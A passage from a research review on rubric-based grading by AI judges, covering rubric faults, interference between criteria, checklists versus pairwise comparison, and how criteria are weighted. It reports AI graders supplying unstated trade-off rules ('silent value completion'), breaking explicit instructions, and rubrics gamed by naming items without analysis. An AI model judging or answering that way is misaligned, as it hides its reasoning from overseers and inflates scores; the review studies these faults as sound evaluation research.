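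They then calculated 17 numerical signals for each rubric. One is the content validity ratio, which education researchers have used since the 1970s. A panel of experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and the ratio is:

**content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel**

The ratio runs from −1 to 1, and if four of five experts call a criterion essential, it is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. GPT-5.5 played all five experts. For a rubric on emergency heart care, its roles included a cardiologist and a records auditor. Other signals are the number of criteria, their estimated relevance to the task and whether any are near-duplicates.

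Each fault affected these measures differently. Hackable criteria lowered the average content validity ratio most, because the simulated experts rarely considered a keyword or a word count essential. Redundancy raised the number of criteria and the measure of overlap. Merging criteria into non-atomic ones raised the average relevance, because a combined criterion covers more of the task. Tuning a rubric to maximise average relevance would therefore favour non-atomic criteria, which are a known fault.

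A simple statistical model trained on the signals identified the right fault in 75.0% of the 480 versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it was wrong, it mostly confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misalignment with rigidity. When the researchers showed rubrics to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to identify the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time.

The comparison gives the statistical model an advantage. It was trained on labelled examples and was given the change in each signal from the undamaged rubric. Claude was given only the task and the rubric. Its test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, for which the right answer was "none", and it got only 18% of these right. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%. Someone checking a new rubric would, like Claude, have no undamaged original to compare it with, so the 75.0% is not a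 good guide to how well the signals would work in practice.

Claude identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification, and this fault also had the weakest effect on the signals. This is probably because a criterion such as "Gives the correct dose" looks relevant and essential. The missing information becomes obvious only when a grader tries to apply the criterion. Nobody graded answers with the damaged rubrics, so the experiment shows which faults are easy to recognise but not how much each one changes a grade.

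### Editing a rubric for an AI grader

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing an AI grader's rubric brought its scores closer to the scores people had already given. The graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both older models released in 2024.

Most of the data came from essays by American school students. One task was to write a persuasive essay, and two were to respond to a passage the students had read. People gave each essay an overall mark and scored it on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The rest of the data came from a test of how well AI models follow instructions, with 50 instructions and five answers to each. Experts gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained exactly two tables.

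The researchers had the grader score the separate criteria in three ways: all in one request, each in its own request, and each in its own request with three scored examples and any available background on how people had done the grading. The table gives the rank correlation with the human scores (Kendall's tau). The essay figures are averages over the criteria.

| Data | AI grader | One request | Separate requests | Separate requests, examples and background |
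|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| First passage | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Second passage | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate request changed the results greatly. When the graders answered all the questions about an answer at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a first impression influences later verdicts. On the essays, separate requests helped Llama a little on all three tasks but barely changed GPT-4o's averages.

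Adding examples and background improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria, by between 0.01 and 0.11. The same edit lowered Llama's agreement significantly on three of the five criteria for persuasive essays. On word choice, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. GPT-4o had started well behind Llama on these essays and the edit brought it roughly level, so the examples may have corrected a problem in GPT-4o's grading that Llama's did not have.

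Examples did not significantly help either model with the yes-or-no questions. These examples came from different instructions with different questions, so the grader could learn little from them about the answer it was grading. In the essay tests, the examples were other students' work on the same task.

The researchers also varied the examples that accompanied the rubric for the overall mark. The essay rubrics originally had 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the persuasive essays from 0.44 to 0.39, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.64 on the second passage. The examples for the persuasive essays included explanations of their scores, while those for the second passage did not, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples. For following instructions, going from no examples to three raised agreement from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from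 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama. Neither gain was statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 250 answers.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement, but their support for this is thin. Their main evidence comes from GPT-4o. On the persuasive essays, which had the most complicated overall rubric, it agreed with people slightly better on most separate criteria than on the overall mark. On the two passage tasks, which had simpler rubrics, agreement was usually higher on the overall mark. However, the researchers never varied a rubric's complexity while keeping the task the same, and Llama's agreement on the persuasive essays was higher for the overall mark than for any separate criterion.

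Only the AI graders used the edited rubric, so the results show how to bring an AI grader closer to people who used the original. Agreement with people is the right thing to check, because a rewrite can make AI graders agree more with one another without bringing them closer to human experts, as Han and Kim (2026) found in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

A grader may also pay too little attention to the rubric. Under the overall rubric for the persuasive essays, graders had to ignore errors in spelling and grammar, while the separate criteria included marks for spelling and grammar. GPT-4o still ranked the essays similarly under both rubrics, with a tau between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with 0.59 for people. Different people supplied the two sets of human scores, which explains part of the gap, but GPT-4o may also have applied its own general standard for a good essay regardless of the rubric.

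### Predicting the verdict without the answer

If a grader's verdicts depend partly on how criteria are phrased, some verdicts should be predictable without seeing the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HealthBench. Four AI models answered its questions, and a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B, marked each criterion as met or not met. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion's text alone.

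The classifier's balanced accuracy on criteria it was not trained on was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on "met" verdicts and its accuracy on "not met" verdicts, so guessing gives 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict would be right for 76% to 89% of the criteria. The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of rubrics for research questions outside medicine.

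This strong association doesn't prove that the wording causes the verdict, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their text shows which. Hardly any answer recommends a double dose of warfarin, so a classifier can safely predict "not met" for that criterion. Criteria that the grader marked as not met also tended to be longer, perhaps because longer criteria usually require more. Words such as "not" and "fails" were also more common in these criteria, but such words often appear in criteria describing errors that most answers avoid. Even a perfect grader's verdicts would therefore be partly predictable from the criteria's text. Isolating the effect of wording requires keeping the meaning fixed, as Han and Kim did, or checking whether the classifier predicts the AI grader's verdicts better than physicians' verdicts on the same answers.

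Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further tests. In one, an AI model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to fail it. Across 493 pairs, the grader judged both answers correctly 37.7% of the time, got both backwards 17.8% of the time, and gave both the same verdict in the remaining 44%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the grader was only moderately better than chance, though some answers may not have met or failed the criterion as intended.

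In the other test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The grader changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The researchers counted every unchanged verdict as a failure, which is too strict, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. An answer about sore throats that never mentions antibiotics fails "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and also fails "States that antibiotics treat viral infections". For the first model, the grader marked both criteria as not met in 82.4% of cases and both as met in only 0.8%, so many of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct.

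Tests that reverse the meaning are still useful, because a grader that ignored the rubric completely would never change its verdict and would therefore get a perfect score on Han and Kim's test. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, however, are weak evidence about the much stronger models that now do most grading.

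## One overall mark, a checklist or a side-by-side comparison

The choice between an overall mark, a checklist and a side-by-side comparison can change the result even when the grader and the answers stay the same.

### The case for each format

A checklist shows the reasons for a score. If an answer about daily aspirin loses a point, anyone can see which criterion it failed and dispute that verdict. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, adds that judging one narrow criterion is simpler than choosing a number that combines many qualities.

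Separate verdicts also show which criteria a grader handles badly. In one test in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026), an AI grader recognised 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, a difference an overall mark would have hidden. Citing earlier research, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend sending each criterion to an AI grader in a separate request. This should reduce the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of an answer influences the verdicts on separate criteria.

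An overall mark can reflect qualities that no checklist names. A senior lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to say beforehand what would make it persuasive. Overall marking may suit people better than AI graders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated marking, cites earlier research suggesting that giving an overall score is harder for an AI model than scoring separate criteria, but easier for a person.

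Comparing two answers is easier still, because the grader doesn't have to decide what deserves a 7 out of 10. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues trace this argument to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one alone. Comparisons can also separate answers that would get the same mark. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, so 67% of answer pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices were more accurate overall.

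However, a grader that has to choose may pick a winner even when it sees little difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale, and the average gap between the two scores was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The same models still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often changed their pick when they repeated the comparison.

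### RAND's test of splitting a rubric

The research organisation RAND tested whether more elaborate methods make AI graders more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the whole rubric in one request and returns a mark.
- **List of items:** the grader judges each item on a list in a separate request, and a program adds up the points.
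- **Criteria decomposition:** another AI model first splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Metaprompting:** an AI model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the grader's error on practice answers.

Experts had already graded all the material: 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online, and 596 responses to harmful requests, which got higher marks the more fully they complied. An error of 0.10 means that a grader's marks differed from the experts' by an average of a tenth of the scale.

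The five graders' error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of two weaker models: GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders, and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, on the harmful requests. This reduction was the main finding and was attributed to the single rubric, but the weaker models used that rubric too. The difference therefore measures how much a better model helps, not how one mark compares with separate criteria.

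The report's full results do allow a direct comparison. Each way of splitting the rubric was suitable for only two of the four sources.

| Material | Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| | Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | Single rubric | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
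| | Decomposition | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.251 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | Single rubric | 0.120 | 0.152 | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
| | List of items | 0.144 | 0.136 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | Single rubric | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| | List of items | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.081 |

The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of the 20 cases, although many of the differences were small. The three exceptions all involved the smaller models on the biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one request.

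The gaps were largest for harmful requests. This may be because the rubric requires a 0 for any refusal, and for any harmful response that doesn't do what the user asked, regardless of other criteria, while a weighted sum of subcriteria can still give such a response some points.

The test of decomposition also depended on how well an AI model split the rubric. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the subcriteria, and a program set their weights using 85 AI-generated practice answers. *RubricBench* found that model-written criteria often miss what experts consider important, so criteria written by experts might have done better.

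How the experts graded probably matters too. They had given each essay one overall mark, using the same rubric that the AI graders received, so the single rubric gave the AI the same task as the experts. The biology rubrics were lists of up to 22 one-point items. Biology was the only material on which judging items separately ever helped, and that method's error fell as the lists grew longer.

The two methods that rewrote the instructions did no better. Metaprompting made little difference on most essays but raised the error on harmful requests to between 0.44 and 0.52. Prompt optimisation raised the error on essays to between 0.20 and 0.33 for four of the five graders, perhaps because it fitted the instructions too closely to the artificial practice answers.

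Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. That is sensible for a short rubric written to produce one mark, and it's cheap, at about $0.19 for GPT-4.1 to grade 47 essays. The evidence doesn't cover a long medical checklist written by physicians, and the graders were older models that do not reason before they answer.

### Which part to split

Other results favour separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues, for example, got a large gain from asking yes-or-no questions in separate requests. Those questions were about definite features of an answer, whereas an essay mark requires the grader to weigh several qualities together.

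The kind of mistake a grader needs to catch also matters. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave AI graders a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and asked whether the reference supported the second answer fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

The graders used three main methods. One was to judge the whole answer for correctness and completeness together. Another was to split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. The third was to split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered each one. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two sets of questions. In the first set, half of the answers left out part of the reference. In the second, half were false, typically common misconceptions.

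| AI grader | Omissions: no split | Omissions: answer split | Omissions: reference split | Misconceptions: no split | Misconceptions: answer split | Misconceptions: reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 71.5 | not tested | 94.5 | 97.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
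| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 95.5 |

Splitting an answer into its claims helps a grader find false claims but not missing ones. An answer about daily aspirin that says only that aspirin can cause bleeding would pass, because its single claim is true. To find omissions, the grader can split the reference into a list of points the answer should contain and check the answer for each one.

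*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites Zhang's work as evidence that an overall judgement can beat one made part by part when completeness matters. That is true if the grader splits the answer, but splitting the reference did best on omissions. A rubric such as HealthBench's is closer to splitting the reference, because its criteria list what a good answer should include.

The grader that split the reference into items led by as much as it did partly because of how Zhang built the test. The incomplete answers contained exactly half of those items, so the grader was checking almost exactly what the labels recorded. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, with more tolerance for omissions, splitting the answer did slightly better than splitting nothing. When AI models wrote the answers, the grader that split the reference marked most of the supposedly complete answers as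 incomplete. A checklist can be too strict in the same way if it demands everything an expert could think of.

### Rubric interference

Sending a whole checklist in one request is cheaper than sending each criterion separately, but the verdict on a criterion can then depend on which others are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In one example, a grader gave an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that criterion alone, but 2 when it judged it alongside two others. The mark for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

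The paper uses four tests, all of which keep the answer and the criterion the same:

- **Expansion:** the grader judges the criterion alone and then with the rest of the rubric.
- **Subsetting:** it judges the criterion in a small set and then in a larger set that contains the small one.
- **Reordering:** it judges the same criteria in a different order.
- **Noise:** it judges the criterion again after the researchers add criteria from unrelated conversations.

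In the expansion test, the open model Qwen3-32B's separate and joint verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time on single criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36% of HealthBench samples. The second figure is much lower because one changed verdict makes the whole sample count as a mismatch. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would match in about 30% of samples.

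Still, 11% of verdicts changed, and chance explains little of that, because repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time. Longer lists widened the gap between separate and joint scores. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's average gap rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

The proposed remedy, SARA, trains a model to judge each criterion in a list as it would judge that criterion alone. It needs no human grades. The model first grades an answer against the whole list, and a program cuts its written analysis into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each passage with only the relevant criterion in view. Training moves the model's prediction for each word towards the copy's. The researchers also shuffle the criteria and sometimes add irrelevant ones,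 so that the model learns to ignore both changes.

On ResearchQA, this raised the share of fully matching samples from 22% to 59% for the small Qwen3-8B. The results on HealthBench were mixed.

| Model | Fully matching samples, before and after | Joint verdicts that agree with GPT-4.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 72.6% → 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
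| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 81.5% → 81.9% |

Qwen3-32B did not become more consistent. Qwen3-8B did, but it agreed less with GPT-4.1, so the paper's conclusion that training preserved or improved this agreement is wrong for that model. The percentages of matching samples are also rough, because they probably come from only the 50 or so HealthBench conversations (a tenth of 500) that the researchers set aside for testing.

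SARA treats the separate verdicts as the standard, but they may not be better than the joint ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged the criteria together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while the two larger models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged the criteria separately. SARA acknowledges that related criteria can supply useful context. GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference, so comparing both kinds of verdict with the physicians' would be more informative.

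Newer models may be less affected by whether they judge criteria separately or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs with human verdicts. It mainly compared these graders with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities without explanation. The graders' accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged criteria separately and in 7 of 27 when they read the whole rubric. This is indirect evidence that average accuracy changed little, although individual verdicts may have changed in both directions. For the OpenAI and Google models, reading the whole rubric at once cost a little over half as much as judging criteria separately.

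### Lawyers try rubrics and comparisons

JudgmentBench (May 2026) uses human experts to test rubrics against side-by-side comparisons. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a private collection of realistic legal work, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for good features and deductions for errors.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to every task at three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions specified the level to aim for on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The researchers generated 50 answers per task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

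The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
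| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the first row, comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless, while the second row shows a modest advantage for comparisons. The rows differ mainly because the rank correlation is calculated after pooling the lawyers' judgements. Between 11 and 23 lawyers judged each pairing of levels in each task. If 17 lawyers each have an independent 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, a majority will pick it about 93% of the time. The actual pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases.

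Pooling helps rubrics much less because individual rubric scores are close to chance. If each score were right 54.2% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 64% of the time, but the pooled rubric scores were right in only 57% of cases. Adding graders can't correct an error they all share, such as one caused by a rubric that gives no points for what makes the excellent answer better.

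Guessing also scores differently on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0 but a win rate of 0.5. On win rate, comparisons beat chance by 16.9 percentage points and rubrics by 4.2, a ratio of four to one. The ratio for rank correlation is six to one, so the measures differ less than they first appear to. Rank correlation is relevant to a benchmark that pools many judgements, and win rate to a law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts. By win rate, even comparisons were wrong a third of the time.

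### Doubts about the lawyers' result

In JudgmentBench, the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. JudgmentBench therefore included a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons. Claude rewrote each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, which stayed the same. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then:

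**win rate before = 50 + Q + L**

**win rate after = 50 + Q − L**

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3, leaving Q = 7.0 of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of that advantage, though the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%. The model predicts a win rate of 57% for answers of equal length, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics on the full set of comparisons.

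This means a high win rate isn't clear evidence of good judgement, though it doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Longer legal answers may cover more exceptions and deserve to win, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers as well as lengthening them. Eight AI graders also recovered the intended order better with comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level 89% of the time, against 46.5% with the rubric. AI graders often favour longer answers too, so some of that 89% may come from a preference for length.

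The quality levels are also open to question. An answer counts as excellent because the researchers told a model to write an excellent one, and nobody independently established that each one was better. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 test pairs. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less impressed by length or cared less about the differences, but seven people are too few to tell.

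The instructions also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. The researchers partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others, though no lawyers judged them. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons on these answers, choosing the one with the higher average level 58% of the time, versus 45% with rubrics.

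The rubric result comes from one set of rubrics, which may not have suited the differences between the levels. When the researchers compared scores on each criterion, excluding deductions, the two answers received the same points about 75% of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six dimensions, but most of these concerned completeness. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning an exception, a passing mention scores the same as a careful analysis.

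Deducting points for faults is also part of why GPT-5.4 didn't score the answers in the intended order. It gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which matches that order, but then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without deductions, its average scores put excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

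Later work suggests that better rubrics would narrow the gap. Han and Kim's CalibratedRubric method drops criteria on which AI graders disagree with one another. The method raised agreement with the human grades on JudgmentBench. The lawyers have not repeated the experiment with improved rubrics, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Choosing a format

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on legal grading, calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is to rank answers. It considers comparisons better suited to leaderboards than to exams, since a student can do better than every classmate and still deserve to fail.

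Which method is faster depends on the number of answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among k answers takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, while scoring them takes only k judgements. At the lawyers' median speeds, ranking three answers takes about 6 minutes with comparisons and 14 with rubrics. With six answers, both methods take about 28 minutes. With ten, comparing every pair takes 86 minutes and scoring takes 47. Researchers can make fewer comparisons by judging only some of the pairs and estimating the rest of the ranking statistically.

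A grader can also use a rubric when comparing answers. The legal review reports that an AI grader that compared answers using a rubric graded US law exams as well as one that scored each answer against the rubric. The review also suggests comparing each answer with fixed examples and giving a reason for every criterion. This might combine the ease of comparing answers with the visible reasons of a checklist, but nobody has tested it yet.

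## How criteria are weighed against each other

When each of two answers is better on some criteria, two people can agree on the criteria and on which answer meets each one better, but still pick different winners because they weight the criteria differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

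| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score** | | | **A 0.70, B 0.30** | **A 0.30, B 0.70** |

With equal weights, the answers tie at 0.50. The four criteria don't determine which weighting to use. A visitor planning a week in the city might prefer the first weighting, and a student late for a lecture might prefer the second.

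### When a rubric settles a comparison

Pan and colleagues treat a comparison as settled only if the same answer wins under every weighting that the rubric permits. One can check this in four steps:

1. For each criterion, subtract B's score from A's. With "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the difference d is +1, 0 or −1.
2. Take one permitted weighting, multiply each difference by its weight w and add the products: **gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ**
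3. Find the smallest and the largest gap that any permitted weighting can produce.
4. If the smallest gap is above zero, A wins. If the largest is below zero, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the campus example, the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the rubric allows the two weightings in the table and every weighting between them, the gap ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither answer wins under all of them.

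The rubric's author can determine which answer wins without fixing exact weights. Suppose the author requires the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight together. A's lead is then at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins under every weighting that meets the requirement.

If one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, it wins under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight. This is called Pareto dominance. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the criteria conflict and the result depends on the rule for trading them off.

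Dominance is common when the criteria are few and broad. Pan and colleagues used HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared chatbots on four broad criteria and chose an overall winner. One chatbot dominated the other in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. The share is probably much lower for a rubric with 11 or 30 specific criteria, because an answer that loses on even one criterion does not dominate.

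Real raters also resolve conflicts in different ways. In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues found 23 conflicts in which all four raters agreed on which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. In seven of these, raters still had opposite overall preferences, and in four of the seven, raters with opposite preferences had given identical scores on every criterion. In 50 pairs without a conflict, no raters had opposite preferences. The numbers are small, and people may also be less consistent when a choice is close, but we would expect this pattern if people agree about the answers and weigh the criteria differently.

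### Other trade-off rules

Adding up weighted points is not the only way to resolve a conflict between criteria. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the verdicts from the earlier aspirin example, which had three criteria about content and three about delivery.

| Trade-off rule | Long answer | Short answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion counts the same | 4 | 4 | tie |
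| Content criteria count double | 7 | 5 | long |
| Delivery criteria count double | 5 | 7 | short |
| Priority: content decides, delivery only breaks ties | 3 on content | 1 on content | long |
| Veto: an answer over 100 words fails | fails | passes | short |
| All or nothing: 3 points for meeting all the criteria in a group | 3 | 3 | tie |

Some rubrics already include vetoes. In PatientAgentBench, for example, serious errors force a score of 1. Deductions are also a rule for trading criteria off against each other, and in JudgmentBench they were enough to put GPT-5.4's average scores for legal answers in the wrong order.

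*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues for the all-or-nothing rule in medicine. In a weighted sum, an answer that gets an urgent decision wrong can make up the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the scores changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. When they sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit only for groups in which an answer met every criterion, the same edit lowered the score by 0.3.

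Grouping did not solve the more serious problem, which is that scores fell little when the most important recommendation was missing. Deleting it lowered the score by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and 0.8 under the grouped version, while a harmless paraphrase also changed scores by about a point. The loss rose to 2.2 points only after the researchers rewrote each group as a single description and added a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

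All-or-nothing groups also magnify grading errors. If a grader is right about each of four criteria 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. A good answer loses all the credit for a group if the grader wrongly marks one criterion "not met".

### AI graders without a trade-off rule

If a rubric doesn't say how to trade one criterion off against another, a grader can call the comparison undecided or supply its own rule. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without stating the extra premise that the choice requires, and they built a test for it called TradeoffBench.

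The questions are simple, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, so that a program can check each answer exactly. The five criteria cover correctness, two required supporting facts, format, length and the use of a particular word. In one pair, both answers are correct, but one runs over the word limit and the other omits a supporting fact.

In the main test, the graders were given a list showing whether each criterion favoured answer A, answer B or neither, instead of the answers themselves. They were told to withhold judgement when the criteria conflicted, meaning each answer was better on at least one, and not to use weights, priorities or a majority vote. Six open models, all running without a reasoning step, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. However, GLM-4-9B named a winner in 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, and the other five models did so in between 9% and 26%.

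When the researchers then swapped A and B, only about a quarter of the original choices (577 of 2,233) went to the same answer again, so most of these errors depended partly on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer came first in 766 pairs. All 577 stable choices went to the answer that won more criteria, following the majority rule that the instructions had banned. That rule in effect gives every criterion equal weight.

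Three models judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, in several formats. Switching on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem of models naming a winner when the criteria conflicted. They did so in 2 of 9,720 such judgements with reasoning on, compared with 2,075 with it off.

In a more realistic test, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, read the answers themselves and judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it withheld judgement all 400 times. Without instructions on how to handle trade-offs, it named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases (29.8% of the 400) it did not state the trade-off it had made. It named a winner 96% of the time when one answer led by four criteria to one, but only 5% of the time when each led on one. When it named a winner and one answer led on more criteria, it always chose that answer.

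The 29.8% measures missing explanations, since the second set of instructions let the model choose a winner without explaining its choice. On real chatbot answers from MultiPref, GPT-6.1-sol gave explanations more often. It named a winner in 36 conflicts and left out the trade-off in six. But a reader who sees only the winner can't tell that the grader added a rule.

A clear rule does not guarantee the right result either. GPT-6.1-sol received the explicit rule for the 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters had found the same conflict, but it still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It applied the rule correctly each time, but its scores on the criteria differed from the raters' scores and did not conflict.

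### Whose scores enter the calculation

Pan and colleagues also tested how much it matters who scores the criteria, this time without an AI grader. Each MultiPref rater had compared two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and given an overall preference. The researchers applied the dominance rule to a rater's own criterion scores and checked whether the winner matched that rater's overall preference. They then repeated the check with the average of the other three raters' criterion scores in place of the rater's own.

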